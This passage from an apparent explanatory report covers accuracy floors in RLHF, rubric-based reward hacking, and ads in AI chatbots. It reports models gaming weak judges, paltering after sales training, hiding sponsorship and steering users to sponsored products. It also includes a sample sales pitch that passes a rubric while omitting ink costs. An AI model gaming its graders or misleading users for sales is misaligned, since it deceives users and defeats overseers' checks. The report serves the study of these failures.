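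Raters also agreed more often when they rated helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). This is a reason to have graders score accuracy on its own, before anyone combines it with how appealing an answer is.

### The released model may miss the floor

In the worked example, the multiplier overshot in both directions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain why this may not stop. In a simple version of the problem, the standard updates circle around the solution and drift outwards. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by

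√(1 + α²σ²)

where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the two sides of the problem affect each other. This number is always greater than 1.

Guarantees for the standard method usually apply to an average over all the versions produced during training, but a company releases only one. If accuracy swings between 0.86 and 0.94 and averages 0.90, the released version could still be the one at 0.86.

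Li and colleagues address this by predicting where the model and the multiplier are heading and basing each real update on that prediction. They prove that the final version converges to the best solution if the policy can take any form. For a real neural network, it only gets close, and how close depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof also assumes that some policy exceeds the floor by some margin, so the guarantee doesn't apply if honest answers can't do that.

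Testing the finished model before release is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a formal version of this test. The method trains a candidate model on part of the data, then uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on the model's average harm at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. If the bound is above a set limit, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the previous model.

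The same test would work for accuracy. With 1,000 held-out answers, a common statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires an average score of about 0.94 to certify with 95% confidence that the true average is at least 0.90. An assistant that just passed could give the false answer in about one conversation in 40. With 100,000 test answers, the required score falls to about 0.904, and the assistant could give the false answer in almost one conversation in ten. A more precise test of the average therefore restores most of the room for false answers that the higher required score had removed.

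The confidence level also holds only for a single attempt. If a company tests 20 candidates that are all below the floor, one may well pass by luck.

### Limits on individual answers

The share of bad answers that an average limit allows is the available margin divided by the loss from each bad answer. In the supplement example this is 0.05 / 0.45, or one in nine. Even an answer that scored zero could appear in one conversation in 19. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove a general version of this and propose limiting the share of failures directly:

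share of examples that get worse by more than τ ≤ α

Here τ is the largest acceptable loss compared with the model before fine-tuning, and α is the share of examples that may exceed it.

Training can't use a count of failures to decide how to adjust the model, because each example counts as 0 or 1 and small changes to the model usually leave the count the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a smoother function that is never below it. If this function stays under α, so does the true share of failures. When a planned training step would break the limit, their method changes the step as little as possible to stay within it. The correction is exact only if each step uses all the examples. With small batches, random errors can still break the limit, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin.

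In tests that fine-tuned models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on data that was half harmful, the method protected safety better than existing defenses. The tests used an α of 5%, which in the supplement example would still allow a false answer in one conversation in 20 and raise conversion to 4.8%.

A limit on the number of failures also ignores how bad each one is. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) make this criticism in *Every Sample Counts* and give every training example its own multiplier. An example that keeps failing gains more weight, and successes on other examples can't offset its failures. In three tasks with small models, this method reduced the worst violations and mostly preserved performance.

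The limit may be impossible to meet for some examples, so the method can loosen it for an individual example, with a penalty that grows with the square of the slack. The false supplement answer needs slack of 0.40 to pass a floor of 0.90. If the penalty is k × slack², it equals 0.16k. The lie gains 0.16 in conversion, so the gain exceeds the penalty only if k is below 1. For the desperate user, the gain exceeds the penalty until k reaches 3.5. The penalty therefore has to be high enough to protect the users who are easiest to exploit. The multipliers also apply only to training examples, and nothing in the method ensures that the limits hold for a new question.

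*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) aims to make a trained model no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. In experiments, the trained model's answers were less harmful than those of a model trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. Applying the same rule to accuracy would prevent training from adding a few serious falsehoods while average accuracy stayed the same. However, the assistant could still tell any falsehoods that the reference model already told.

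Other methods check answers just before users see them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) samples answers and rejects some to control the expected risk, which still permits occasional violations. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets thresholds on several scores and replaces an answer that fails with a short refusal. An assistant could instead fall back on an answer from a model that never trained on sales. Such a check would block the false supplement answer even if the trained model still sometimes produced it, but the answer that omits the side effect would still pass.

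### What the guarantees assume

These methods can show, to varying degrees, that a measured score stays within its limit, but they depend on the score measuring the right thing. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method of Moskovitz and colleagues to a model with 7 billion parameters, using a larger "gold" reward model to supply the true scores. The constraint kept the measured reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change.

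Training had led the model to write more answers unlike those the measuring model had learned from. The measuring model agreed with the gold model in 75.91% of comparisons for familiar kinds of answers, but in only 58.10% for unfamiliar ones, which is not much better than guessing.

The choice of grader can determine whether a multiplier seems to work. When Chittepu and colleagues graded their results with trained reward and cost models, changing the multiplier clearly changed the helpfulness and harm scores. When they graded the same kind of results with GPT-4o-mini, the scores hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models, which suggests that both of its scores mostly reflected a single overall impression. A developer who used such a grader to enforce an accuracy floor might be selecting for answers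 that sound good instead of accurate ones.

The score also may not measure the answers people receive. Entesari and Fazlyab limit how far the probability that a model produces a set of approved safe responses can fall. This is convenient for training, but it doesn't measure what the model writes instead of those responses.

Most of this evidence concerns harmful content, and none of these experiments trained a general assistant with both an accuracy floor and a conversion reward. The same mathematics applies to accuracy, but accuracy is probably harder to measure than harm. A grader can often recognize instructions for a crime from the text alone, but checking a claim about a supplement requires facts that may not be in the answer.

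## How well does an accuracy rubric hold up when a model is trained against it?

An accuracy floor requires an accuracy score. For open-ended advice, a judge model usually assigns that score using a rubric. The score can be wrong for two different reasons.

Suppose a user who prints about 20 pages of text a month asks whether the P200, an invented inkjet printer that is cheap but uses expensive ink, is a good buy at $79. If the rubric requires the answer to state what the ink costs, the judge may misapply it and give credit to an answer that says only that cartridges are easy to find. A better judge would help with this problem. But if the rubric never mentions ink, even a perfect judge will give full marks to an answer that leaves out the printer's main drawback.

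Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used medical and scientific questions that involved no selling, so their results show what happens to a rubric without pressure from sales.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the share of the rubric's points that the answer earned:

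reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

A rubric for the printer question might give 2 points for stating the price, 3 for stating the cost of ink and 1 for not exaggerating the savings. An answer that states the price and doesn't exaggerate the savings, but omits the cost of ink, earns 3 of 6 points, a reward of 0.5. If the judge wrongly counts the answer's remark that cartridges are easy to find as stating the cost of ink, the reward is 1.

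The four main training runs covered medicine and science, each once with a weak *training judge* (the judge that supplies the reward) and once with a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as *held-out judges*, which graded the model's progress but never supplied reward. On answers written before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

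Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel unanimously rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65%. By the end, about two thirds of the model's apparent new progress was credit that no panel member would have given. In science, the rate rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate started at about the same level and rose by about as much.

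An outside test confirmed that training with the weak judge eventually made the model worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model scored 0.214 before training, 0.293 at step 200 and 0.277 at step 450. The weak judge's scores did not show this decline and were highest at or near the end of training. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

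It is less clear how much of the strong judge's remaining 15–28% is error. The researchers also compared all the judges with human experts, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and the strong judge scored 80, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when the two disagree. The weak judge was not far behind, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But the judges were grading ordinary answers from GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained to exploit them.

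### How judges give undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and had language models sort them by cause. Three mistakes accounted for nearly all of them in roughly equal shares (the printer examples are invented):

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** A criterion asks for the price of the printer and of the ink, and the judge accepts an answer that gives only the first.
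- **Reading between the lines (34.6%).** The answer says that the printer takes color cartridges, and the judge credits it with a warning about running costs.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion asks for the cost per page, and the judge accepts the number of pages per cartridge.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. Stronger judges seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. This suggests simple precautions when writing a rubric, such as splitting compound criteria and stating the exact figure in each one.

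Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also devised a warning sign that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

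The average is per token, which is a word or piece of a word. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

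The rubric defines the target, so if it leaves out the cost of ink, the model can close the gap completely without mentioning ink. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but a later comparison showed that the medical answers had become worse in ways the rubric mostly didn't cover.

### Why a fixed error rate is not fixed protection

A company might test its judge before training and find that it passes 95% of sound answers and only 10% of misleading ones. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the model's answers are misleading. If 100 of 1,000 answers are misleading, the judge passes 10 of them and 855 sound ones, so about 1% of the answers that pass are misleading. If 600 are misleading, it passes 60 of them and 380 sound ones, so the share is about 14%.

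Training could push the model from the first situation towards the second, depending on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose the reward for an answer is its conversion rate if it passes and zero if it fails. As in the supplement example, misleading answers convert 20% of users and sound ones 4%. If the judge's mistakes are random, and it passes 10% of misleading answers and 95% of sound ones, the average reward is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 for a misleading answer and 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 for a sound one. Training then favors sound answers, and would keep favoring them until the judge passed more than 19% of misleading ones.

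Real judges tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose this one always catches nine in ten misleading answers and always passes the tenth, because it relies on a trick that the judge doesn't recognize. That trick earns 0.20 every time. If 10% of answers are misleading at the start and the KL weight β is 0.05, the formula for the trained model's probabilities gives:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Average reward | Share after training |
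|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.038 | 75% |
| Misleading, judge catches it | 9% | 0 | 4% |
| Misleading, judge misses it | 1% | 0.200 | 21% |

The judge now passes 86% of misleading answers, up from 10%, and 23% of the answers it passes are misleading. The judge hasn't changed, but the model no longer writes the answers on which the company measured the judge's error rate.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and reward hacking as growth in the bias. Noise largely averages out over thousands of answers, but training can keep increasing the bias.

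In the medical run with the weak judge, undeserved credit affected about 10% of all criteria before training and made up 65% of *new* credit by the end. These percentages measure different things, but a developer who saw only the first would have had little reason to expect the second. Judges therefore need retesting during training, on answers from the current model.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

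To study the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

Without the rubric, the panel gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

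| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% went to checking correctness or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, while its score on the correctness and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

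Longer answers contain more claims and therefore more false ones. When the researchers followed the same questions through training, answers that met more of the "include this" criteria had more false claims, but not a larger share of them. Much of the decline in correctness may therefore have come from answers making more claims.

The panel's instructions may also explain part of its preference. When judging without the rubric, the panel was told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, correct answer. That standard is reasonable, but it penalizes the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged. The researchers also ran each setup only once and did not test whether a better-balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

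A rubric that lists many facts to include would probably encourage a shopping assistant to give long answers with many claims about products. A conversion reward would then influence which true facts the model chooses.

### Misleading without saying anything false

Models already present facts selectively when a company tells them what to promote. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in seven scenarios where the company's interests conflicted with the user's. In most, the model worked for a travel site that instructed it to favor certain airlines. The study created the conflict through instructions alone and trained no model on sales, so its results can only suggest what a conversion reward might reinforce.

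In one experiment, the user asked each model to book a particular flight costing between $500 and $699. The model also had information about a sponsored flight on a similar schedule for $1,200 to $1,500. A judge model found no false statements about the cost, duration or stopovers of either flight in any reply. Yet most models usually brought up the sponsored flight, which the user had not asked about.

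Many models also described the sponsored flight more positively than the requested one. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so an honest comparison should favor the sponsored flight at most half the time, even ignoring its price. Among replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast described it more positively in 93–97% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 0–4%.

On average, models concealed the price in 21% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, mostly because of a few older or weaker models. They concealed the sponsorship much more often, in 65% of those replies. Claude 4.5 Opus never hid the price, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of such replies. A rubric that checked only the stated facts would have passed nearly all of these answers.

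*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them open models that were not in the original study. When the user had no particular flight in mind, the open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted payday lenders to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials. An assistant can make such a recommendation without saying anything false.

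The researchers also added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table may explain only part of the drop, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to 2.4%. Few users would think to make either request, but a rubric could require a comparison in every recommendation.

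### Can a judge recognize a misleading answer?

A company could also ask the judge directly whether an answer misleads, but judges disagree about this much more than about simple facts. Maier and colleagues had several models grade the same 1,000 replies. The judges mostly agreed on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight. But GPT-4o flagged 33% of replies as concealing the sponsorship, while GPT-OSS-120B, the *strong* judge in the medical experiment, flagged only 5%. Their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). There were no human labels for concealment, so it is unclear which judge was right, but a company could get very different results depending on which it chose.

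An early mistake in the same study made the measured rate of concealment 3% instead of about 96%. The judge could see the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the model's instructions, and counted that word as disclosure to the user.

People also find these judgments hard. Liang and colleagues found that paltering (misleading with true statements) became 57.8% more frequent in their simulated shop after training. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The shop's data listed this filter for a $302 model but did not specify the filter for a $268 one. Before training, the chatbot recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised its bagless design and did not mention that its filter was unknown.

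When ten people judged each of 30 other conversations for paltering, they barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.11 where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. The judge model matched the majority in 70% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. The judge may therefore be useful for blatant cases, but there is no clear standard to train a judge on in subtler ones.

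### A sales pitch with a perfect score

The printer question shows how such an answer can pass a factual rubric. The P200 comes with one ink cartridge, which prints 120 pages, and each further cartridge costs $24. At 20 pages a month, the user will print 720 pages in three years and need five more cartridges, which brings the total cost to $199. The M10, an invented black-and-white laser printer, costs $129 and comes with enough toner for 1,000 pages, so it would cost this user $70 less.

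The assistant replies:

> Yes, the P200 is a good choice for light home use. It costs just $79, connects over Wi-Fi and has 4.4 stars from more than 2,000 buyers. It also prints in color, so you can use it for photos. A laser printer such as the M10 costs $129 and prints only in black and white.

Suppose the rubric gives 2 points for the correct price, 1 for saying how the printer connects, 2 for naming an alternative with its price and 3 for making no false statements. The answer earns all 8 points, because every fact in it is true and "a good choice" is an opinion. But it leaves out the cost of ink, which would probably change the user's mind. It has three sentences on the P200's strengths and one on the M10's price and weakness. It also presents color as an advantage to someone who prints text.

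An honest answer that recommends the M10 can also earn 8 points. When both answers get the same score, even a tiny reward for sales of the P200 is enough to train the model to recommend the P200, and using a better judge would not prevent this.

### Criteria that are harder to game

The evidence suggests that judges would be bad at applying the obvious fix, a criterion that the answer must not leave out anything important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes, comparing each altered note with its original. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or changed content but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. When the missing fact was critical, the best design scored only 0.68.

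*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found something similar with worked solutions to problems. After the researchers deleted a required step, judges still passed the solution 78–99% of the time, and the largest judge did no better than the others. Passing some of these solutions was defensible, because the judges had to assess whether the answer followed, not whether every step was there. The result still suggests that a judge will miss a gap unless the rubric specifies where to check.

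Naming the missing fact is therefore better, because the judge then only has to check whether it is there. To find out which facts to name, a company can look for bad answers that its own rubric would pass. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats up to seven times.

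Here is one round of the same process, done by hand, for three criteria that would catch the printer pitch:

| Criterion | Answer that games it | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Names a cheaper alternative | Names a $49 printer with terrible reviews, which makes the P200 look better | Names the product that meets the user's stated needs at the lowest three-year cost |
| Mentions a drawback | Notes that the P200 comes only in white | States that ink brings the P200's three-year cost to about $199 |
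| Describes both products in equal detail | Gives the M10 just as many words, all about its weight and noise | Gives the price, three-year cost and main limitation of each product |

The word "stated" matters in the first repair. Without it, the model could rule out the M10 by suggesting that the user will want color. The repairs also need reliable product data. A program could calculate the three-year cost of every printer in the catalog only if the seller supplies the price and page count of each cartridge.

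Tests of the automated version are encouraging. Across nine sets of paired answers, rubrics written in one go identified the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics from several methods, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Repairing a rubric can also make it less accurate. When the researchers had a model list possible defects without using the bad answers, accuracy on one set fell from 74.7% with the unrepaired rubrics to 69.1%. They suggest that such repairs can penalize valid answers. In the printer case, a rule that every answer must compare running costs would wrongly penalize a reply to someone who only asked what size of paper the P200 takes.

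The process also depends on the judge that confirms each defect. If the judge fails to detect that the printer pitch leaves out the cost of ink, it will reject the attack and the rubric won't change. Because judges detect omissions poorly, people who know the products should probably check the attacks the judge rejects as well as those it confirms.

Naming more facts could also bring back the padding seen in the medical experiment, because the model has more to include. Yang and colleagues mostly avoided this by revising criteria instead of adding them. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. A company could penalize length and require the cost of ink to appear next to the purchase price, so that a long answer can't hide it. It could also leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found makes the rubric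 harder to exploit.

Even so, an answer can meet all three repaired criteria and still steer the user:

> The P200 costs $79 and the M10 costs $129. With ink, the P200 comes to about $199 over three years, while the M10 stays at $129 but can't print in color. If there's any chance you'll want color, I'd go with the P200.

The last sentence still steers the user toward the more expensive printer, and it would be hard to write a criterion that prohibits this without also prohibiting reasonable advice. But the user can now see that the P200 costs $70 more and decide whether color is worth it.

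## Does choosing ads in a separate system keep answers independent?

An assistant has no incentive to steer anyone towards the P200 printer if neither its training nor its instructions favor that printer. A company can try to arrange this by having one model write the answer without access to information about advertisers or their bids, and a second system choose an ad to show beside the answer.

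Answer independence then has an exact meaning. For every conversation,

P(answer | conversation, ads and bids) = P(answer | conversation)

Independence here means that the amount advertisers offer to pay doesn't change the probability of any possible answer. This condition applies only while the model is writing the answer, so a model could meet it and still have learned during training which kinds of answers lead to sales.

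### How ChatGPT's ad system works

ChatGPT's ad system is a well-documented example. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported how OpenAI has built it:

1. The answer model writes its reply. It doesn't wait for the ad system, so a fault there can't delay the answer.
2. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads that match.
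3. A language model trained for this job reads the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Separate checks cover each candidate's eligibility, relevance and engagement, and filters apply targeting rules, policies and budgets.
5. An auction program, not the language model, decides the placement and the price.
6. A last check drops ads that are unsuitable or late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

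On this account, information flows from the conversation to the ads and not back.

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than a click is worth to them. Weighting by relevance lets a well-matched ad beat a higher bid. The page doesn't give the weights, but a common version multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance. If a printer maker bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and an ink refill service bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, the scores are 2.0 and 2.4. The refill service wins and pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched the printer maker's score.

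The ad system uses sales data by design. OpenAI selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can ask it to optimize for views, clicks or conversions. Advertisers pay per click in some conversion campaigns, but the system still optimizes their ads for sales.

This is a change from the launch in February 2026, when OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. OpenAI reported that by the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or outcomes. Ad selection had shifted from matching topics to getting clicks and sales, while OpenAI's promise about answers stayed the same.

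Choosing ads in a separate system should keep answers independent. It confines the optimization pressure from sales data to a part of the product that users can recognize as advertising, but the pressure isn't reduced and still reaches users through the ads. A selector that reads the conversation and learns from purchases could learn that people with money trouble click on loans, and no accuracy rule for answers would stop it. Protecting users from this requires rules about where ads may appear. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guardrails help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable and sensitive contexts.

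*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the public statements of other companies, which set different limits on where ads can appear. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answer, with a short text explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Google's ads can appear above or below its AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results) and, in some countries, inside them. Anthropic promises that conversations with Claude will have no ads.

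### What can outsiders check?

Anyone with a free account can see whether ads have labels and where they appear. Researchers can also study who gets them, as Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) did in a large-scale analysis, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. But the separate models and code are inside the company, and the description of them is OpenAI's own. That description has been consistent. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* shows that OpenAI was already describing separate systems when the ads began.

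Outsiders could partly test whether answers are independent of ads by asking the same questions from accounts that receive ads and accounts that don't, or before and after a brand starts a campaign, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends the brand. If advertising raised the share of answers recommending the brand from 20% to 30%, about 290 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 per group. Researchers could therefore catch strong favoritism, but a slight bias spread over thousands of products would be much harder to find.

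Comparing accounts also can't show whether training on sales data has slanted the model's answers. If the same model serves both groups, any such slant will be the same in both.

### Designs that put sponsors in the answer

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), writing from inside Alibaba's shopping business, argue in *LLM-Auction* that choosing ads in a separate system fails to make full use of a language model. If a company picks the ads before the model writes, it has to fix their number or position in advance, and the auction can't take account of how ads and text will affect each other. If it holds the auction afterwards, between several finished answers, it has to spend computing power generating all of them. They propose having the language model itself act as the auction.

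Their model reads the question, the user's profile, the available ads and the bids, then writes a single answer with ads in it. Training aims to maximize

sum over ads of (advertiser's value × click rate) + λ × Ω − β × KL

Bids stand in for the advertisers' values, and a predictor trained on past clicks estimates the click rates. The score Ω (omega) falls when an answer breaks rules about inserting ads, and the last term is the usual KL penalty.

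In the experiments, Ω penalized formatting errors and the use of too many ads. Neither has much to do with whether the recommendation is right for the user. Zhao and colleagues note that the same formula could include a score for trust or accuracy, which would bring back the difficulties of weighted sums and imperfect graders.

The printer example shows how raising the bid changes the advice even though the user's needs stay the same. Suppose an answer that recommends the P200 gets a click on its ad 30% of the time, and one that recommends the M10 but mentions the P200 gets a click 5% of the time. Each has one correctly formatted ad, so Ω is the same for both. At a bid of 2, the P200 answer scores 0.5 higher, and with β = 1 training multiplies its odds against the M10 answer by about 1.6. At a bid of 10, it scores 2.5 higher, and training multiplies those odds by about 12.

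Zhao and colleagues prove that under the best solution to their objective, raising a bid never lowers the advertiser's expected clicks. This is desirable in an auction, because advertisers should get something for their money, but it also means that answers depend on bids, except where bids happen to make no difference. In their tests, bids had no meaningful relation to clicks before training, but after three rounds, higher bids consistently brought more clicks.

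In tests with simulated users, a model with 4 billion parameters earned 60% more per question than the best earlier method. It inserted fewer ads, 2.44 per answer instead of 3.33, and the simulated users clicked on 76% of them instead of 55%. Fewer and better-matched ads would benefit readers. But revenue fell by 55% when the click predictor no longer had access to the text of the answer, which suggests that much of the gain depended on how the answer presented the products. These results measure clicks, revenue and the training reward, and provide little evidence about the quality of the advice.

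*AdSteer* (2026) adds the practical objection that a model trained on a fixed set of ads needs retraining when the set changes. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the probability of each next word to work a chosen ad into the text. This is easier to maintain, but sponsors still affect the wording.

### A minimum price for entering the answer

Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, share the aim of blending ads into answers, but they object that earlier auctions force irrelevant ads in. Their auction includes ordinary, unsponsored content as a competitor. An ad is eligible only if

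bid ≥ value of the unsponsored content / relevance of the ad

The better the unsponsored content and the less relevant the ad, the more the advertiser must bid. In one test the question was what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The unsponsored content had a relevance of 0.80, which their formula converts to a value of 2 × 0.80^0.8, or about 1.67. That gives these minimum bids for the first sentence of the answer:

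| Advertiser | Relevance | Minimum bid | Actual bid | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 2.50 | 3 | Yes |
| SunWing | 0.62 | 2.70 | 3 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2.74 | 2 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 2.84 | 1 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 3.41 | 2 | No |

The auction then picks at random among the eligible ads and the unsponsored content, with better odds for higher bids and greater relevance. Its formula gives the unsponsored content about a 35% chance of being chosen for the first sentence.

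The screening improves on auctions without it, one of which produced an answer advising travelers to Hawaii to protect their skin with NovaSkin. But advertisers can still pass the screening by bidding more. NovaSkin could qualify by raising its bid to 3.50, without becoming any more relevant. The company running the auction also chooses the number 2 in the formula. If it chose 1, all the minimum bids would halve, and WanderBite and NovaSkin would qualify at their current bids.

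"Quality-preserving" is also a generous description of the output. In an average answer of three sentences, between 1.7 and 2.2 carried an ad, depending on the version. One sample answer calls SunWing "your trusted partner for seamless travel across the Pacific". Han and Dai measure quality by how similar in meaning the answer is to one without ads, so a false claim about an airline's punctuality might barely change the score. They suggest that future measures could include factual accuracy.

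The version with the highest quality earned more per ad than its unscreened counterpart (1.63 compared with 1.06), but it showed fewer ads and so earned less per answer (about 2.7 compared with 3.2). A company under pressure to raise revenue would therefore have a reason to loosen the screening.

### Separate software, shared text

Some designs fall between ChatGPT's box and a fully blended answer. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), the model first writes an answer without ads. An auction then inserts fixed ads between the answer's sentences without changing those sentences or their order. The bids therefore don't affect the answer's own words, but the reader has to work out which sentences are ads.

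Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PILA*, argue that handling ads and answers in one model inevitably harms the answer, so they give the ads to a separate module. Ads never reach the original model, but the module rewrites its finished answer to include the sponsor, so the user never sees the original text. Separate systems therefore keep answers independent only if the user also receives the answer model's text unchanged.

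### Does it matter who does the promoting?

Wu and colleagues showed that most models will promote a sponsored flight when instructed to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured whether people follow such recommendations. They recruited 2,012 frequent ebook readers in the United States. Each chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. A fifth of the books on display were sponsored. These were picked at random, so on average they were no better or worse for the reader than the others.

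Some participants used a search page. The others talked to one of five leading models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were five conditions:

| Condition | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed first in the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Shown first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
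| Chat persuasion | Model told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | Same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | Model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

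Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference. Telling the model to persuade added 34 percentage points, and the effect was similar for all five models. The goal the company had given the model mattered far more than the chat format or the position of the sponsored book.

The models did much of this by underselling the alternatives. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These two tactics had the strongest association with a sponsored choice, but the models picked their own tactics, so the experiment can't prove that these caused it. The models also wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. Outright fabrication was rare, so an accuracy rubric would have missed most of this. With neutral placement, the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same way.

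### Why labels are a weak substitute

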